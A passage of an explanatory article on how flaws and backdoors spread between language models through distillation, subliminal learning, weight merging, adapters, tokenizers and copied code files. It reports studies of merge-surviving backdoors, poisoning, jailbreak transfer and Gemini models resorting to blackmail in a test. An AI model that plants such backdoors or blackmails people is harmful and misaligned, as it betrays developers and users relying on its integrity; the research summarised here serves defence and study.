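If the prompts do contain the trigger, the student may not need a backdoored teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained some students with no teacher at all, using human-written answers and 150 examples of the trigger followed by a refusal. When the trigger was always at the end of the request, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students had. Only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher. Anyone who found the same backdoor in a teacher and its student could wrongly conclude that the student had inherited it, when both had learned it from poisoned data. *A Survey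 of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an on-policy attack that raises the same doubt, because it combined a backdoored teacher with prompts containing the trigger.

Distillation also changed what set off the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma teachers with the trigger at the end of requests, then tested them with it in the middle. The teachers still refused 44% to 89% of the time, but their students refused only 10% to 14%. The equivalent Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests that ended in another odd pair of letters, and their students refused 44%. In both cases the student's backdoor was narrower than the teacher's. When the trigger appeared at random positions in the training data, the Gemma students' backdoor was broader than the teachers'. Someone who knows exactly how the teacher's backdoor works may therefore test the student with the wrong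 inputs and find nothing.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

A flaw with a rare trigger affects few of the teacher's answers, but a trait that is always active can leave traces in any answer, even one on an unrelated subject. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published a later version of the work in April 2026.

Researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format or referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students trained this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, while students of a teacher with no favourite named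 the same animal or tree 12% of the time. Harmful tendencies passed in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems. But it depended on which model the student was built from. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model.

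Cloud and colleagues proved that one small training step on the teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same weights. An invented model with two weights, a and b, both initially 0, illustrates why. Its liking for owls depends only on a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training a teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its number from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to write the number 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls. In a student from another base model, the weights that control the number might not affect its liking for owls.

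For real models, let Δ be the change in weights that separates the teacher from the shared starting point, and let J be a table of how much each output changes with each weight. One small step on the teacher's output changes the student's weights by approximately

η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If we multiply this change by Δ weight by weight and add up the results, as with the gradients in fine-tuning, the sum is η times the squared length of JΔ. A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The sum is zero if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student learns from.

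The approximation holds only while the teacher is close to the starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small image classifiers and found that students at first improved as their teachers moved further from the shared start, then got worse. They also planted a flaw that made a teacher confuse trousers with sandals, and trained students only on its answers about handwritten digits. In a very narrow network, the students made the planted error about 41% as often as the teacher. In two networks of a type common in image recognition, almost none of the flaw passed to the students. So even when teacher and student share the same starting weights, the teacher's ordinary answers may pass on little of a flaw in another skill.

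### How reliable the effect is

In language models, subliminal learning depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a by-product of training with adapters (LoRA is the usual kind). In their tests, it was strongest with adapters of medium width and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights.

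In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this result by choosing the best learning rate for each width, and found that transfer fell steadily as the adapter became wider. A student with the narrowest possible adapter named its teacher's favourite animal, the cat, as its own 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights on the same 25,800 number sequences. With far more data, students that trained all their weights also picked up the trait. Other ways of restricting how much the weights could change also strengthened the effect, so it isn't limited to adapters. The researchers reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so these figures are towards the upper end of what to expect in practice.

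A student may also show the trait only in conditions like those of its training. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in 0.9% when given Qwen's standard prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its experiments used *steering vectors*, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait. Students trained on a steered teacher's text always learned the teacher's pattern internally, but did not always show the trait in their answers.

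Skills can pass in the same way as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and students with the same base model then learned from its answers. The best student counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a student that learned from the unmodified base model's answers. A student with a different base model, Nvidia's Nemotron, gained nothing. *Beyond Owls* also reports that subliminal learning can pass on backdoors.

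Evidence that test knowledge passes through number sequences is mixed. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and students that learned only from the teachers' numbers did better on GPQA. The smallest Qwen student answered seven more of the 198 questions correctly, but it also gained four when its teacher had never trained on GPQA. The difference was clearer on ARC, an easier science test, where the same student rose from 50% to 56% with a teacher that had trained on ARC questions and fell to 47% with one that had not.

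### Traits that pass between different base models

In subliminal learning, some traits can pass from a teacher to a student built on a different base model when the teacher's answers are ordinary text. Subliminal learning may therefore matter beyond families of models that share starting weights.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train students from three other base models. They then gave the students business decisions that involved a risk of harm. A Qwen2.5 student avoided the harmful option 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For a student based on IBM's Granite, the figures were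 28% and 52%. Teachers made from a Mistral model had weaker effects, and the Granite student hardly responded to them.

Part of the signal was in the about 2% of word positions where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23 percentage points to 10, and the gap between the Qwen2.5 students fell from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not narrow either gap. The difference also remained when another model rewrote all the answers. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the subliminal signal. The trait in Tang and Yen's experiment therefore probably passed at least partly through the content or style of the answers, which a student from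 any base can learn.

A teacher can also influence a student without writing any text. Tang and Yen found the same kind of difference with on-policy distillation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that harmful tendencies pass to the student when the teacher only scores the student's text.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes why removing the examples in which a trait appears can fail to keep that trait out of a student model. The company's researchers studied three traits of its Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told that they are wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. The student doubted the year and resorted to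 blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The negative emotion was weaker with Olmo's prompts than with Gemini's own, but it depended little on which model had written the answers.

For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Removing these prompts had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the year, but keeping them and replacing the teacher's answers with Olmo's eliminated the doubts. Role-play prompts and blackmail followed the same pattern. A likely explanation is that a student with no examples about dates extends what it has learned from the teacher's other answers, while a different teacher's answers about dates teach it something else. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, so the researchers don't think subliminal learning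 was the cause.

An open replication with models from different companies produced a similar pattern. Training on answers from a Gemma teacher raised a Nemotron student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 9%. A Qwen student trained on the same teacher's answers almost never blackmailed.

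### Late flaws in popular teachers

In distillation, a flaw can pass to the student if it enters the teacher at any time before the teacher writes or scores the student's training data. A late flaw that affects many answers is more likely to spread than an early backdoor with a rare trigger.

Distillation can also spread a flaw beyond its own family. In the invented family described earlier, D had no children, so a flaw that entered there reached no other models. Suppose D's owner publishes D's answers, and 40 developers each use them to train a student from an unrelated base. If the flaw passes to a quarter of the students, it reaches 10 models and possibly their descendants. A flaw that started in A, D's parent, would first have to pass to D. If that step has a transmission rate of 0.8, the flaw would reach 8 of the students on average.

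DeepSeek R1's answers have been used to train models in three families. A family tree based on weights places R1's distilled students under Qwen and Llama, and Olmo, whose training data includes R1's answers, in a third family. A flaw that was common in those answers could have entered models in all three families, though none of these models descends from R1 by weights.

An early common ancestor can still help a late flaw spread because it gives teacher and student the same starting weights, but the effect also depends on how far that ancestor had progressed through pretraining. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used checkpoints from the training of a small Pythia model as teachers and students. Transfer was weak when both came from early checkpoints, even though the teachers had learned the preference well. It was generally stronger when both came from later ones.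 The checkpoints did not have to be identical, and numbers from teachers at one checkpoint sometimes affected later students more than students from the same checkpoint. Developers who build on the same finished base model share a late checkpoint, where transfer was generally stronger.

### The comparison with horizontal gene transfer

Distillation has a close equivalent in bacteria, though not among the cells of an animal. A bacterium can pass a piece of DNA to another that isn't its offspring, sometimes of a different species. This is called *horizontal gene transfer*, and it is a major reason why antibiotic resistance spreads. As with distillation, a trait can enter a distantly related lineage long after the two separated, so a family tree no longer predicts which members have the trait. Closely related bacteria also tend to exchange DNA more easily, similar to how subliminal learning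 works best between models with the same base.

Distillation differs from gene transfer between bacteria in what is passed on. The receiving bacterium gets a copy of the DNA itself, which biologists can match letter by letter to its source, whereas a student model gets examples of the teacher's behaviour and develops its own weights to reproduce them. The student's version of a flaw may therefore be weaker, narrower or broader than the teacher's.

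A bacterium can also pass on an inactive gene, because it copies its DNA whether or not the gene has any effect. But a backdoor can reach a student model only if it influences the teacher's answers, probabilities or scores during distillation. A backdoor that stays completely inactive on the developer's prompts would therefore pass to every exact copy of the teacher's weights but to none of the teacher's students.

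## Merging and adapters: models with more than one parent

Distillation can pass a flaw between models that share no weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, so a merged model may inherit a flaw from any of its parents, or lose it because the other parents don't have it.

Developers usually merge models that people have fine-tuned from the same base for different purposes, such as mathematics and programming. The result can often do both. The common formula is

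merged weights = base + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

Here Δ₁ is the first parent's weights minus the base's weights. Its *coefficient*, λ₁, sets how much of that difference is added to the merged model. The merged model also includes the base's weights once, in full.

### Three parents at one third each

Suppose a flaw consists of adding an amount f to certain weights, and a developer merges three fine-tuned models with coefficients of one third.

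| Where the flaw is | Amount in the merged weights |
|---|---|
| In the base, and no parent altered it | f |
| In the base, but one parent's fine-tuning removed it | 2/3 f |
| In a fine-tuned model from which two of the parents descend | 2/3 f |
| In one parent only | 1/3 f |

In the second row, the parent that lost the flaw has −f in its change, and a third of that enters the merge.

When the coefficients are equal and add up to one, the amount that enters the merged model is the share of parents that have the flaw. If a base has two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, and a developer merges all eight great-grandchildren equally, a flaw that began in the base enters at full strength. A flaw that began in a child enters at a half, one that began in a grandchild at a quarter, and one that began in a great-grandchild at an eighth. These are the same fractions as in the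 idealised embryo, and no other way of making models follows the halving rule as closely.

The coefficients don't always add up to 1. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular method that gives every parent a coefficient of 0.3, however many there are. With six parents, the coefficients add up to 1.8. A flaw in only one parent then enters the merged model at 0.3, and a flaw in the base enters at 1. A flaw that all six parents inherited from a fine-tuned model, but that the base doesn't have, enters at 1.8, so it is stronger in the merged model than in any of the parents.

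### Why a third of the change is not a third of the flaw

The formula describes weights, and a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The model's internal activity often comes close, though. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build on earlier evidence that when two models share a base, the activity in each layer of their merged model is close to the average of the parents' activity. If the first parent has a share α and the second 1 − α, the difference from that average is at most

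½ × α(1 − α) × C × d²

where d is the distance between the parents' weights and C measures how sharply the activity curves between them. The limit is highest for an equal merge, and it quadruples when the distance doubles. The approximation is therefore best for models that fine-tuning has changed only a little.

Even if the merged model's activity were the exact average of its parents' activity, its answers might not be an average of theirs, because a model often picks the option with the highest score. Suppose that on a triggered input, the planted answer leads the normal one by 9 points in a backdoored parent and trails it by 3 points in each of two clean parents. In the merged model, the planted answer leads by (9 − 3 − 3)/3 = 1 point, so the model still gives it every time. If the lead in the backdoored parent were only 5 points, the lead in the merged model would be −1/3, and the backdoor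 would never work. Before merging, either backdoor would have worked every time.

### When merging removes a backdoor

Merging can work as a defence against backdoors. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, planted five backdoors in copies of BERT that made the model classify positive film reviews as negative. The backdoors succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model cut the rates to between 35% and 66%.

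Averaging only the five backdoored models, without a clean one, worked better still. The backdoors' success rates fell to between 4% and 49%, because each backdoor was in only one of the five parents. Much of the remaining misclassification was ordinary error, since a model with no backdoor also misclassified 4% to 41% of the triggered reviews. Accuracy on normal reviews stayed at about 93%.

In another experiment, the clean parents were trained on different collections of reviews. The table shows results for two of the backdoors and gives a range where the researchers tried several combinations of clean parents.

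| Clean parents | Coefficient of the backdoored parent | Success rate, rare-word trigger | Success rate, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 78–99.5% | 24–99% |
| Two | 1/3 | 22–54% | 6–31% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13% | 5% |

The backdoors weakened as the coefficient fell, but at a coefficient of one half, the outcome depended heavily on which clean model was the other parent. The amount of training also mattered. When Arora and colleagues trained a backdoored model for nine passes through the data and its clean partner for only three, the backdoor's success rate in the merged model was 67%, well above the other combinations they tried. Longer training tends to move the weights further, so half of the backdoored model's weight change was probably larger.

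The defence also worked for Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much larger language models, and for merges with public models whose training the researchers knew nothing about.

### When a backdoor survives

Attackers can design a backdoor for merging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues designed the first one, for image classifiers. Yuan, Xu and colleagues designed one for language models in *Merge Hijacking* (2025), using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested the first design in larger merges, and *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in image generators. All four studies also merged models with ordinary backdoors, most of which had worked almost perfectly before the merge.

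| Study | Merge | Ordinary backdoor after merging | Backdoor built to survive merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chi and colleagues | 6 parents at 0.3 each | 1–5% | 98–100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 parents | 0% | 100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 parents at 0.1 each | 0.2–0.3% | 27–84% |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | 2 parents at 0.5 each | 0–0.2% | 0% in one case, 48–100% in three |

The first and third rows show results for the simplest ordinary backdoor, a fixed patch in the image. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tried other attacks, and one that adjusts its trigger during training kept a success rate of up to 28%.

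The difference between the last two columns is much larger than the effect of the coefficient. An ordinary backdoor almost disappeared at a coefficient of 0.5, while a specially designed one could survive at 0.1. Adding parents did little to stop the special designs. Yuan and colleagues' backdoor succeeded every time with two to six parents, and it still worked well when the flawed parent's share was 0.2, though not at much lower shares. The success rate of the backdoor in *BadMerging* fell from 100% with two parents to 92.5% with eight. Its coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so the fall must have come from the other parents' changes interfering with the backdoor.

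A surviving backdoor can also affect skills that came from other parents. In *BadMerging*, a flawed model for recognising everyday objects gave the merged model a backdoor in recognising cars, a skill that came from a clean parent. The backdoor worked 96% of the time.

An attacker can exaggerate the planted change so that it still works after merging dilutes it, but this can make the flaw easier to notice. Yuan and colleagues tested an older attack of this kind at two strengths. The weaker version's success rate fell from 100% to below 1% after merging. The stronger version's stayed at 100%, but the flawed parent got every example of its ordinary task wrong, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it.

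Merging can also spread poor behaviour more generally. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, as evidence that one badly behaved parent can make a merged language model less safe. Together with the results on averaging, this suggests that a majority of clean parents helps against many flaws but doesn't guarantee a clean merged model.

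### Merges designed to remove flaws

Some newer defences do more than average the models together. Zhu and colleagues trained an extra clean model to counteract backdoors and merged it into a model that had the *BadMerging* backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and the model's average accuracy across six tasks fell from 64% to 59%. When they redesigned the backdoor to resist this defence, its success rate still fell from almost 100% to 2.4%.

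Zhang, Guo and colleagues instead look for parts of each parent that react strangely to distorted inputs, and shrink those parts back towards the base model. No backdoor succeeded in any of their 14 test merges, including the three where plain averaging had left a strong backdoor, although image quality fell in some cases.

This second defence assumes that the base is trustworthy. Shrinking the parents' changes dilutes a late flaw by bringing the merged model closer to earlier weights that don't have it. If the flaw were in the base, the merged model would only move closer to flawed weights, and defenders would have no clean ancestor to use instead.

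### A weakness that all the parents share

The *BadMerging* backdoor enters late in the lineage, through a single fine-tuned parent, but Pawlak and colleagues found that its trigger also exploits a weakness in the base model that every parent inherits. An ordinary trigger works only on a model trained to respond to it, but triggers of this kind can work on a merged model even if all of its parents are clean.

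Zhang, Chi and colleagues had measured the two parts separately. With their standard merging method, the special trigger succeeded 18% of the time on one task and 34% on another when no parent had a planted backdoor. A planted backdoor with an ordinary trigger succeeded 22% and 6% of the time. Together they succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, far more than the sum of their separate rates, as one would expect if each part helps push the planted answer past a threshold.

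Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest the same thing. The attacker controlled one of six parents, and the trigger made the merged model misidentify cars. But the trigger also worked 79% of the time on the separate car model, which the attacker had not altered.

Merged models can also inherit a vulnerability to jailbreaks from their base model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports on ten models, each made by merging two of five fine-tuned models. The merged models refused almost all plainly worded harmful requests, so merging had not damaged their safeguards. Jailbreaks could still transfer to them, which the paper attributes to a weakness inherited from the shared pretrained model. This agrees with the earlier finding that jailbreaks developed on a base model work well on models fine-tuned from it.

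Because several paths lead from the base to a merged model, merging can also change how often an early flaw is passed on. Suppose each of three parents independently keeps a flaw from the base with probability 0.8, and the merged model shows it if at least two of them do. The probability is then

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so the merged model is more likely to have the flaw than any one parent. If each parent kept it with probability 0.3, the result would be 0.216, which is lower than for one parent. A merge of this kind acts like a majority vote, making common flaws more common and rare ones rarer. The vote would make less difference if the parents tended to keep or lose the flaw together.

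### Diluted repairs and hidden flaws

The formula applies to repairs as well as flaws. Safety training usually comes late, so merging can dilute it too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merging two chat models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, each with its own base model, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. That knowledge probably came mostly from pretraining, so both parents already had it.

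A merged model can also show a flaw that none of its parents showed. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack on nine language models in which the manipulated parent refused harmful requests, but the merged model complied with up to 85.4% of them. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a similar backdoor and recommends checking models both before and after a merge. Cleaning the flawed parent before merging only partly weakened this backdoor, and fine-tuning could activate it before the merge.

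Flaws like these enter the lineage at the manipulated parent, although they first become visible in its child. Dating them by their first appearance would place them one generation too late.

### Flaws that travel with adapters

Users normally add an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a base model with a coefficient of 1, so it isn't diluted as weights usually are in a merge. They can often add the same adapter to other models fine-tuned from that base, because the weight matrices have the same shape.

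A late flaw can therefore spread across branches that separated long before it appeared. Suppose a base model has four fine-tuned children, each with 25 descendants. A flaw that enters one of the four can reach only that model's 25 descendants. If a flawed adapter appears years later and people attach it to 15 models in each branch, the flaw can reach 60 models. An ordinary family tree would place the adapter under the model its maker trained it on and miss most of these uses.

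Laufer and colleagues found that adapters seldom have recorded descendants, but people may still use them often. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a typical case, in which someone downloads an adapter from a public site, merges it into the base model and uses the result. The merged model may never appear on the site. The user has the adapter's weights but can't independently check who made it or what data it was trained on.

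Combining an adapter with others can still dilute it. *LoRATK* (2024) reports that when a backdoored programming adapter was merged with a clean mathematics adapter, the backdoor succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 0% when both adapters were clean. Zhu and colleagues merged six image classifiers fine-tuned with adapters, one of them backdoored, and found that the backdoor succeeded 86% of the time. Their defence cut this to 4%. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) cite earlier work in which malicious adapters kept their useful skill and their backdoor after merging with harmless ones.

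These experiments show that a flaw in an adapter can survive a merge. None tested one flawed adapter on many different descendants of a base model, so it is unknown how often a flaw would work in distant branches. It might fail in some, because the adapter's effect depends on the weights around it, which each branch has changed differently.

An adapter resembles a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA, separate from the main chromosome, that one bacterium can pass to another. In both cases, the recipient gets an exact copy of the added material and keeps what it already had. Adapters are therefore a closer match for gene transfer than distillation is.

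### Recombination, chimeras and averages

A merged model resembles a sexually reproducing animal in having more than one parent. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange long stretches of DNA, a process called *recombination*. A mutation on one of a parent's two copies of a gene still reaches about half of the children, who inherit it whole.

When a flawed model and a clean one are merged equally, the result has half of the planted change, and repeating the merge with the same parents and coefficients gives the same weights. About 50 of a hundred offspring of the same two animals would inherit the mutation, but a hundred repeats of the merge would all have the flaw or all lack it, depending on whether half the change is enough to cause it.

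Some merging methods are slightly closer to recombination. DELLA, which Yuan and colleagues tested, drops part of each parent's change, weight by weight, before combining the rest. But a backdoor usually depends on many weights, so DELLA doesn't pass it on as a unit the way an animal passes on a gene. The backdoor that Yuan and colleagues designed still succeeded 95% to 97% of the time with DELLA.

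A *chimera* is an animal whose cells come from two or more embryos. Each cell keeps the DNA of its own embryo, so a mutation from one embryo stays intact in that embryo's cells and doesn't spread to the others. The nearest equivalent in AI is a system that runs several models together without combining their weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested one such method, MaxFusion, on image generators. In one case, a backdoor worked 100% of the time after the models' weights were averaged but never worked with MaxFusion. Some backdoors still worked with MaxFusion when both models had one.

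Averaging resembles *blending inheritance* more than it resembles either of these. In that theory, which many nineteenth-century biologists believed, a child's traits are a mixture of its parents'. Critics of Darwin pointed out that blending would halve a new variation in each generation until nothing useful remained. Genetics later showed that genes don't blend, but averaging does blend the weights of merged models. After three rounds of equal merging with clean relatives, one eighth of a planted change would remain. The backdoor it created might stop working as early as the first round or still work after the third.

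## Flaws in tokenizers, files and code copied with the weights

Merging blends the parents' weights, but developers usually copy the other files a model needs from a parent unchanged. A flaw in one of these files can pass down a lineage without weakening until someone replaces the file.

### What a model needs besides its weights

The *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model uses that number to look up the token's *embedding*, a row of weights that represents the token in later calculations. The *architecture* is the model's sequence of calculations. A configuration file lists the architecture's dimensions, such as the number of layers, and program code performs the calculations. The weights are stored in a file whose format determines how a program reads them.

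Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but not the tokenizer, files or code copied with them. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined the configuration files of 317,133 language models and found a core of 68 structural settings that survived reuse. Derived models more often dropped peripheral settings, such as how much randomness to use when generating text. The researchers compared only the names of the settings, not their values.

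The tokenizer is especially hard to change because the embeddings depend on it. A developer who replaces it has to retrain the model's input layer (Câmara, 2026, *Inherited Weights*). Câmara, who founded a Brazilian AI company, counted the tokens that different tokenizers need for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer needs 5.3 times as many tokens for the Bengali text as for the English, compared with 1.7 times for a 2024 tokenizer from OpenAI. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on Bengali may improve its answers, but it won't reduce the number of tokens needed to write the same text.

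Family trees based on weights miss some of this inheritance. Longpre and colleagues count a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, so they exclude models that reuse only the architecture or code. Such reuse is common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) counts 288 core blocks of code in Hugging Face's main software library that come from another model's code. A programming error in one model's code could therefore reach a model with separate weights.

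### Flagged models and their children

Many model files use *pickle*, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data. A program that opens a pickle file may run those instructions, so an attacker can hide malicious code in what looks like a file of weights. SafeTensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) is the largest study of how such flaws spread. It starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged. The scanner looks for code that runs when a program loads the model, unsafe operations that run when someone uses it, and backdoors in the architecture.

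Only 136 of the flagged models, or 0.8%, had a declared fine-tuned child. Together they had 419 children, 43 of which were also flagged. Three parents had 182 of the children. YOLO11, which detects objects in images, had 100, and the other two had 50 and 32.

The 43 flagged children are about 10% of the 419, but this is not a transmission rate, because many of the children were never scanned and may have undetected flaws. If the scanner had checked only 100 of them, for example, the flagged share of those checked would be 43%. A child's flag may also be for a different flaw from its parent's. Calculating a transmission rate would require the number of children checked for their parent's particular flaw and the number of those that had it.

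The figures suggest that flagged models cluster in families. The scanner had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so flagged models make up at most about 1.2% of those scanned. Children of flagged models were flagged at about eight times that rate, even with every unscanned child counted as clean. Some of this could come from developers of related models using the same tools, without any flaw passing from parent to child.

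However, of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. (This is more than 43, perhaps because it includes derivations other than fine-tuning.) In the other 3,708, the flaw either entered with the child or came from a parent that the scanner failed to flag.

In one family, 20 of the 24 fine-tuned models kept their parent's pickle file format, and only four had moved to SafeTensors. The parent is a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that classifies text as positive or negative. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and the scanner had flagged its pickle file as able to run arbitrary code. Most of the 24 fine-tuned models had never been scanned, but several had set off warnings about their pickle files.

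In this family, the transmission rate for the file format was 20/24, or about 0.83. The rate for malicious code would probably be much lower. When developers fine-tune a model, their software loads the parent's weights into memory and later saves the new weights to a new file. Instructions hidden in the parent's file may run on the developer's computer, but they don't normally end up in the child's file. Someone who republishes the parent's file without opening it, however, copies the instructions exactly. The 20 children may have inherited a risky format without any harmful contents, and some may have kept it only because their software used it by default.

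Flagged models spread to far more software projects than to derived models. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DistilBERT alone appeared in 449 repositories and 82 public web applications. A reference doesn't prove that a program ever loads the model. The researchers also looked more closely at code that used 289 flagged models and found 533 places where a program would load a risky file without using an available safeguard or through a function that had none.

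### Code from the original provider

Most models on Hugging Face run on code in a shared library. A model with a new design may need code that the library doesn't yet have, so its provider publishes that code with the weights. To load the model, users must let this code run on their computers, usually with the same access to files as any other program they start.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share is much higher among the models people are most likely to build on. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models require users to run the provider's code. They add that thousands of fine-tuned models inherit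 this requirement, though they don't give an exact count.

The timing of new repositories fits this pattern. Siddiq and colleagues counted 3,405 new repositories with custom code in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and a record 4,898 that April, when Meta and Alibaba released Llama 4 and Qwen3. They attribute the peaks to people adapting the new models, but they did not trace individual repositories to their parent models.

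A model can inherit a requirement to run custom code without inheriting a flaw. An automated check found possible security weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and most of its warnings were of low severity. But the requirement can let a flaw in later. A child can either keep its own copy of the code or load it from its parent's repository each time it starts. If it loads the code from the parent, anyone who gains control of the parent's repository can change what the child runs, unless the child's developer has fixed the version. The flaw would then reach children that already existed when it entered, which a mutation in a body cannot do.

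### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Most language models use a tokenizer built by *byte-pair encoding*. The method starts with very short pieces of text and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Developers often build the tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data but almost absent from the model's then gets a token whose embedding the model never properly learns.

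Such *under-trained tokens* can make a model produce nonsense or answer a different question from the one asked. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many open models for suspicious embeddings, then tested whether each model could repeat the corresponding tokens. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

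A model can inherit this flaw by reusing a tokenizer, even if it copies no weights. GPT-J and Phi-2 were trained independently of GPT-2 but use its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2 model they tested, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. The Reddit username is in the vocabulary of all three models, but it was among the confirmed tokens only in GPT-J and Phi-2, probably because their training data differed more from the data behind the tokenizer.

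OpenAI's models show how widely a flaw in one vocabulary can spread. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Of its tokens with more than two Chinese characters, 47% came from unwanted text, mostly advertising for gambling and pornography. The researchers asked several models to repeat these tokens and ordinary Chinese ones.

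| Model | Ordinary tokens repeated correctly | Polluted tokens repeated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older tokenizer) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 37% |

GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same tokenizer. OpenAI has not fully disclosed how these models are related, but the shared tokenizer is enough to explain why they have trouble with the same phrases. The older GPT-4-turbo does not have this flaw, so the flaw entered with the new tokenizer rather than with the company's first models.

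Fine-tuning does little to repair under-trained tokens. In most models, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the text, apart from a slight shrinking of all the weights that some developers apply. Fine-tuning data rarely contain these tokens, just as clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Even extensive further training may not help. Land and Bartolo found some of the same faulty tokens in a Mistral model and in Rakuten 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with more pretraining and extra Japanese vocabulary. Rakuten 7B also had new faulty tokens, including a fragment of the Japanese name of Waseda University.

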